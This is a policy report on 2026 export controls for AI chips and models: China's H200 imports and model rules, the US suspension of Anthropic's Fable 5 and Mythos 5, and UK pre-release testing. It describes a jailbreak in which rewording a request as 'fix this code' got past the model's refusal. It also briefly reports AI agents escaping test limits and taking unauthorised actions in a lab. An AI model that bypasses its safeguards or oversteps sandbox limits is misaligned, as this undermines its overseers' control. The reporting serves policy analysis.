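China's policy on the H200 is harder to determine than America's because officials have mostly instructed companies in private. In December 2025, the planning and industry ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what purposes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials considered requiring companies that imported H200s to buy Chinese chips as well, and one proposal set a fixed ratio between the two. Meanwhile, Nvidia was telling customers that the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s would ship by mid-February.

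In January 2026 China reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200 chips, with the first shipments to go to three internet companies. Yet by May, when the ten American approvals became known, Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after receiving guidance from the Chinese government.

Engadget, citing Reuters, gives several reasons for the guidance. China wanted its companies to support domestic chipmakers, and unspecified changes on the American side had triggered the new advice. Officials also feared that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because Washington required them to pass through the United States so that it could collect its tariff and inspect them.

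In July 2026 an American official described exports so far as "minimal". CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that month that they could get permission for limited quantities. The chips were to be for training models, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, so even if the American licences covered 750,000, Chinese companies could lawfully receive only about a quarter of them.

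Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the following months. Small quantities also came in through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) on the unofficial mainland market, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

In early November Reuters reported the stockpile of about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's accounts do not obviously match that figure. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At the unofficial server price of a year earlier, about $37,500 per chip, that would buy some 64,000 H200s. This is consistent with a handful of companies receiving 10,000 each, but one quarter's sales would not account for the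 Hong Kong stockpile. Nvidia may have sold the stored chips in other quarters, or may not yet have counted them as sold.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused the deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure American regulators. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before the announcement over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities link to Chinese intelligence.

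Both explanations may be right, since Nvidia would have lost little by giving up sales that Beijing was already blocking. Its near-term sales forecast, which covers December, includes no licensed Hopper chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

The halt came a day after BIS issued its remote-access rule, so Chinese companies faced new limits on both buying chips at home and renting them abroad in the same week. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had already ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

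### What a model needs before the Chinese public can use it

China also controls which AI models companies may offer to its public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only internally is exempt.

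For a public chatbot, a filing works much like a licence, because the provider has to satisfy the regulator first. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists "a licencing regime" among the burdens on the country's AI industry. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued guidance on what the assessment involves. Providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a separate set it ought to answer.

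The measures do not ban foreign models as such, but a foreign company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to meet the same requirements, and the authorities can have its service blocked if it does not. Under the 2024 guidance, companies that build a public service on someone else's foundation model should also choose one that has already been filed. A Chinese retailer could therefore test an American open-weight model in its own offices, but would be subject to the filing system once it used the model in a public shopping assistant, even if the model had passed a safety test in London or Washington.

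### Foreign access to Chinese models

Foreigners can still use China's leading models, though Beijing has considered limiting their access. In July 2026 officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese ones.

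On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The bans would cover, for example, AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. For the most capable general models, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under this control if it met any one of three tests:

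- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of calls from users.

The first threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk estimates that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount of computing. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Counting parameters catches more Chinese models because many have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of a very large network at a time and so needs less computing to train. The top-ten test is much vaguer because the draft does not name the rankings that count.

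Under a separate control, companies would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. The Straits Times treats this as an additional condition for the 2-trillion-parameter test, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, list the two separately. On the newspaper's reading, a developer could export a model of any size without a licence if the model had not been trained on such data.

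For a model that meets the tests, the need for a licence would depend on how foreign customers get access to it.

| How foreign customers use the model | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights the developer newly publishes | Automatic licence available |
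| On the Chinese provider's own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On another company's servers abroad | Licence |

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to put an unpublished version of a restricted model on a Brazilian bank's own servers in São Paulo, but not to let the bank send questions to the model over the internet. This protects the technology inside the model while leaving companies free to sell its use. ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, because weights already in the public domain would stay exempt.

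The commerce ministry says the controls would keep AI under human control and out of the hands of malicious users, and that they are not aimed at any country. But in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

One part has applied since 16 October. It requires companies to register with the ministry before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. Registration gives the government advance notice of these deals but is not a licence. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk interprets the clause on foreign control as writing that case into the rules, so that moving a company's headquarters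 would not remove its technology from Chinese jurisdiction.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. If China adopts them, a single model could need permission from both governments. For example, if Alibaba trained a model with 3 trillion parameters on licensed H200s and wanted to install it on a German carmaker's servers without publishing it, it would need a Chinese licence because of the model's size. It would also need American authorisation because of the chips, unless the original H200 licence application had named the carmaker.

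## The June 2026 order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by nationality

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. By contrast, China's draft controls of October 2026 would leave foreigners free to use the strongest Chinese models over the internet.

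### From release to recall and back

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, so the Commerce Department kept its existing powers under other laws.

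Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the release of both models to 9 June. Some legal summaries give April for Mythos 5, apparently through confusion with an earlier Mythos model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Anthropic could not have submitted Fable 5 to the government's new test, which did not exist yet, but American officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried to break the safeguards before the launch.

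The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and disabled both models that evening. Its other models stayed available.

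On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could vet a short list of users. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the department lifted them for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

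### What Anthropic agreed to

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

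Anthropic published more detail than the government did. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use the bypass that had alarmed officials. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during routine coding more often than before. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order looks weaker.

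None of the published terms concerns nationality. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 with the same safeguards as Americans, which suggests that the government had from the start been worried more about the safeguards than about who the users were. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give further partners access to Mythos 5, but on 30 June it was still coordinating with officials over which ones, at home and abroad, should have it.

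### A licence requirement for one company

Companies can normally check the published regulations to see whether an export needs a licence. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately. BIS has used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, including Nvidia's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes them as fairly common in the semiconductor trade, where they concern specific buyers and often come before a public rule.

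Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person. BIS grants such licences for particular transactions, so Anthropic could not have applied for them one by one for Fable 5, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The Commerce Department also did not need other departments to agree. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement with less internal scrutiny than it gives a licence application.

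### Why Americans lost the model too

The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule in the export regulations. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in Seattle who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa has therefore exported it to India. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a colleague with a green card could see the design without a licence.

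Lutnick combined this with an ordinary control on sending the models abroad. If his letter covered use over the internet, as Anthropic assumed, it applied as follows:

| User | In Chicago | In Paris |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen | No licence | Licence |
| French citizen with a green card | No licence | Licence |
| French citizen on a work visa | Licence | Licence |

Anthropic could have kept out most users in Paris within hours by blocking foreign internet addresses. It was harder to identify French citizens in Chicago, because an internet address doesn't indicate the user's nationality.

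To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each user, verify it, and stop people from lending out verified accounts. It would have needed employers to do the same for everyone on a company account. Checking the users of apps that other businesses build on Claude would have been even harder, since Anthropic receives the app's requests but normally does not know who typed them. For example, a bank that used Claude to answer questions about fees would have had to ask customers for their passports first.

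According to a commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The company may therefore have been preparing to split the service by nationality.

The government may have wanted the full shutdown. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a phone call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to people familiar with the call, Amodei said the order meant the company could not keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also concludes that the government was trying to block Fable 5 for Americans as well. Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power over sales to Americans at home. But Anthropic could not apply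 the order only to foreigners, so the order led to a full shutdown that the department probably could not have ordered directly.

Allies got no better terms. Prime Minister Keir Starmer reportedly asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, but an unnamed American official called the idea of exempting another country "completely illogical". The official's view makes sense if the concern was that users could bypass the safeguards, but American users could bypass them just as easily as British ones.

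### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

In a 2026 analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the first ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that ground against every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. The order did not restrict Americans in the United States, at least on paper, even though they could also pass accounts on to Chinese intelligence, a risk the government might cite to justify restricting Canadians.

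It is also unclear what the government was controlling. Export law covers commodities, software and technology, and it defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified that item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the control applied to the model's weights, to its outputs or to any use of the running model.

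The law applies most clearly to the model weights, because they are the technology itself. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the weights, so restricting the weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

Outputs could count as technology if, for example, the model wrote out information necessary for using a controlled cyber weapon. This would cover an exploit sent to a hacker in Minsk but not a contract summary sent to a lawyer in Toronto. Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention outputs.

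That leaves access, which has the weakest support in the regulations. BIS's advice to cloud providers in 2009, 2011 and 2014 points against treating remote use as an export, and in a 2016 rule BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, but computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. A Fable 5 user gets even less, because the program never leaves Anthropic's servers.

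The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities this way. Heavy use can transfer part of what makes a model valuable. But reverse engineering does the same for software, and the regulations still exempt object code. The argument also supports limits on bulk use much better than a ban on asking a single question.

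Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving foreigners from American servers and withheld only the weights. But it had little reason to test that reading, because it risked criminal penalties.

The procedure also drew objections. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler's answer is that "is-informed" letters need no interagency review. That may be enough for the military intelligence ground, but it does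 not obviously cover the second ground, which has its own procedure.

Anthropic never took these questions to court. Thezvi thought the company would probably win on the merits but would lose most of its chance of a settlement by suing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority.

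### How serious was the bypass?

Rozenshtein relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

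The danger is that someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. On this view, it hardly matters if the first flaws testers found were trivial, because a safeguard had failed and nobody knew what else would get through.

Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, described a much less alarming experiment in remarks that thezvi quotes. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked several models to look for security problems. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when the researchers told it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned the results by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says one output showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic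 repeated the tests, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The disagreement is about which of Fable 5's abilities the technique unlocked. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the technique bypassed only refusals within that margin. Thezvi suggests testing this with unpatched code that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot, to see whether someone using the technique on Fable 5 does better than someone using those weaker models. A clear improvement would support the government's position. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no results from that evaluation.

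Transformer quotes an official who gave Axios a different reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Giving defenders more time is a sensible aim, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find and repair vulnerabilities. The bypass concerned safeguards on Fable 5, not Mythos 5.

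More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Other critics objected that the decision was arbitrary. The government applied no published threshold and reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber capabilities. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials left themselves little evidence to rebut the charge that they acted out of hostility, though none of this proves that they did.

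Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if a third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. The June order had neither a published assessment nor those protections.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government partly relaxed the order, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. DW reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming it, as calling this a short-term step towards broader availability in the coming weeks.

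This restriction was gentler. OpenAI had not yet put GPT-5.6 on general sale, so its customers did not lose a service they relied on. The published accounts also describe a list of vetted partners and no nationality test, so a company not on the list had to wait whether it was in Boston or Berlin.

However, a request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion could sue over the Anthropic letter because the government had issued a binding requirement. If OpenAI left a business off its list, that business's complaint would mostly have been about a private company's choice of customers.

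The request also carried some pressure, since OpenAI complied two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw two models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies had learned BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they ignored the executive order's process. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework coercive in practice, which seems fair given that remark.

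### The comparison with encryption

The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s. Netscape, for example, offered its web browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many for an attacker to try. Foreign programmers could write their own strong encryption, and American programs reached other countries anyway. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

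In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. He sees the same risk for AI models. The comparison is sound in that respect, because both products have a worldwide market and important defensive uses, and a foreign bank that loses an American model overnight has a reason to keep a Chinese one in reserve.

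The comparison with encryption software works less well for enforcement. An encryption program ran on the buyer's own computer, so the American seller could not switch it off once a copy had reached Oslo. Fable 5 ran on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners, and Anthropic ended everyone's access in one evening. A government can therefore control a hosted model far more effectively than it controlled encryption software. However, answering a Norwegian's question from a server in Virginia may not be an export, whereas sending a program to Norway plainly is.

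The free-speech arguments also differ. Programmers publish source code for other people to read, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted that encryption code could be protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing. Fable 5's users, by contrast, never see its code. Legion argues instead that the model is informational material, which Congress has exempted from presidential sanctions. Harvard Law Review notes that export law has no such exemption.

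Models with published weights are much closer to the encryption case, because their developers cannot recall the copies.

### After the control on weights ended

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was still in the regulations, though BIS was not enforcing it. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said on ChinaTalk that the administration had introduced new controls on models while declining to enforce the existing ones. BIS formally removed the weights control in November 2026. The removal eliminated the clearest published rule under which a developer might need a licence to send weights abroad, but it did not affect people who use a model over the internet, because the control had never covered them.

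BIS can still send is-informed letters, and the November rule doesn't resolve any of the objections to using them for model access. The government does gain a new argument from the rule, because BIS now officially treats remote use of chips as something an export licence can govern. But the rule attaches that licence to a shipment of hardware or a change in how someone uses it, and no chip goes abroad when Anthropic uses a data centre in Virginia to answer questions.

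Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a holding category the export regulations reserve for such cases. Every developer would then know the threshold before releasing a model, although BIS would still have to show that access counts as an export.

The Treasury Department's sanctions powers are another possibility, because they already cover some cloud services for Russia. But they exempt informational materials, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. Congress could settle much of the question by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026.

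Until a court or Congress decides, the government's power over access depends mostly on how quickly it can act. A developer that receives a letter on a Friday evening has only hours to decide whether to risk criminal penalties, while a court could take months to rule on whether the developer needed a licence.

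## British government testing of American models before release

In June 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. In September it reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as well. AISI is a state research body that tests frontier models, often before their release. It grants no licences and cannot stop a launch, but a government that wants to regulate models built elsewhere must either test them itself, as Britain had chosen to do, or rely on someone else's tests.

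### Access without a legal right

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, on a simulated 32-step network attack. It was the first model to finish the attack, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers then cited the results in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also had access to Fable before its release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

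Developers provide this access voluntarily. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and giving it that power would require legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit in November 2023 (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

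AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, says the institute has "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. These are voluntary, so a developer can leave out a particular model without breaking any law. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She was writing about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July, but the question soon applied to AISI's access too.

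### September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. AWS (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with Mythos 5.1 keeping its full cyber and biology capabilities. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it before launch, a first for a major model. De Zoete later confirmed in a letter to an MP, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

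AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. De Zoete said so in the same letter, as did a Cabinet Office spokesperson. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did get access to an older Anthropic model, Mythos 5, which it began testing that month after long negotiations.

Anthropic has given no public reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarizes the Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, presents this suspicion as fact, but the restriction came more than three weeks before the first report of an American request.

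Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard, but no named official on either side had done so. The request had no legal force, but Anthropic had seen in June that a disagreement with the government could have consequences.

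The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position and that AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had been working with the United States "to retain access", without saying that it had ever lost access. He told Bloomberg he was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models. Asked how long access would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology (NDTV Profit).

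Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The request must have begun before Politico heard of it, and neither government has published the date it ended. It is also unclear whether AISI missed any model besides Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September, but the press accounts do not establish whether AISI had seen them.

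By late autumn AISI again had pre-release access, at least from OpenAI. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. OpenAI says the institute worked with a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Who should test first

A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners. The official said this was because "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If that was the policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing Fable or GPT-6 Astra before release, perhaps because American agencies had finished with those models sooner.

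It is reasonable for the American government to want access to models first. If a model can find unknown flaws in federal software, officials would rather repair them before more people can use the model. But giving a model to a few government testers in London is very different from releasing it. Delaying AISI's access protects American systems only if AISI might leak or lose control of what it receives. That risk is real, since in August AISI caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab. On 1 October, AISI described security changes to its test environment and the work that remained.

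Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute offers a less technical explanation. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious".

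The British government mainly argues that the risks cross borders. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Star reports funding of £360 million for AISI and about $10 million for CAISI for 2026, though the British figure may cover several years. Making AISI wait could therefore mean the larger team starts last. If American agencies used all 30 days that the June executive order allows them, AISI might have no time left to test the model before the developer's other partners got it.

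### What Britain would need from an American test

Britain could avoid the dispute over access by accepting American test results. It would first have to know that the Americans had tested the product in question, including its safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, so a test of whether Fable 5.1 refuses to write malicious code cannot reliably show whether Mythos 5.1 would refuse. Testing the underlying model with its safeguards off would be relevant to both, but would overstate what an ordinary Fable user could do.

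For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warned that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The models had to take over the research systems of a fictional company, Zero Energy. They started with a connection to its network but no passwords, and AISI had not planted any weaknesses for them to find. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

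A foreign regulator would need to know the test conditions behind the headline of Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). According to the article, no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A laboratory that rebuilt the same network without the mistake might get a lower success rate, even though both laboratories had measured the model properly.

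Reports differ even on the speed of the attack. TRT Haber reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 of computing, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The first figures are presumably from the fastest run. They might be useful for assessing the risk from a single lucky attacker, but comparing two models calls for the median and the number of runs.

Disclosure may be the hardest condition to meet. The June executive order called for a classified American cyber test, so Britain might learn a model's result without learning how the testers reached it. Britain also withholds information about its own testing. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI their latest models, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*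 (2026). The two governments could exchange full reports in confidence and publish only summaries, but they would have to agree who may see details of a working attack and whether the developer may object.

British testers would also need prompt notice of changes to models and their safeguards. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The median time on Zero Energy fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 between the two models, so a regulator relying on GPT-6 Astra's result would have underestimated its successor. Safeguards can change even faster. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 when it returned in July, without training a new model. An agreement could require notice of both kinds of change and specify which changes invalidate an earlier test.

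### How closely testers agree

AISI belongs to a group of national institutes that it now calls the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent things about a text it had been given. A second exercise, in 2025, compared the safeguards of two models across ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes found that people still had to check the verdicts of the AI models used as graders. A third exercise tested agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, and focused on testing methods.

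These exercises are useful for writing a common protocol, but they are weak evidence that an American and a British team would reach the same finding about the next model like Mythos. The first two used models with published weights, so each institute could run its own copy without asking the developer. A closer precedent came in late 2024, when the American and British institutes examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They mostly ran different, complementary tests, which saved effort but left little basis for measuring how well their results agreed.

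Some disagreement is inevitable even with identical methods, because a model does not do the same thing on every attempt. Take the result of three successes in ten for Mythos Preview. Suppose the true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent. If a second laboratory also makes ten attempts, the probabilities are:

At most one success: 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 15%

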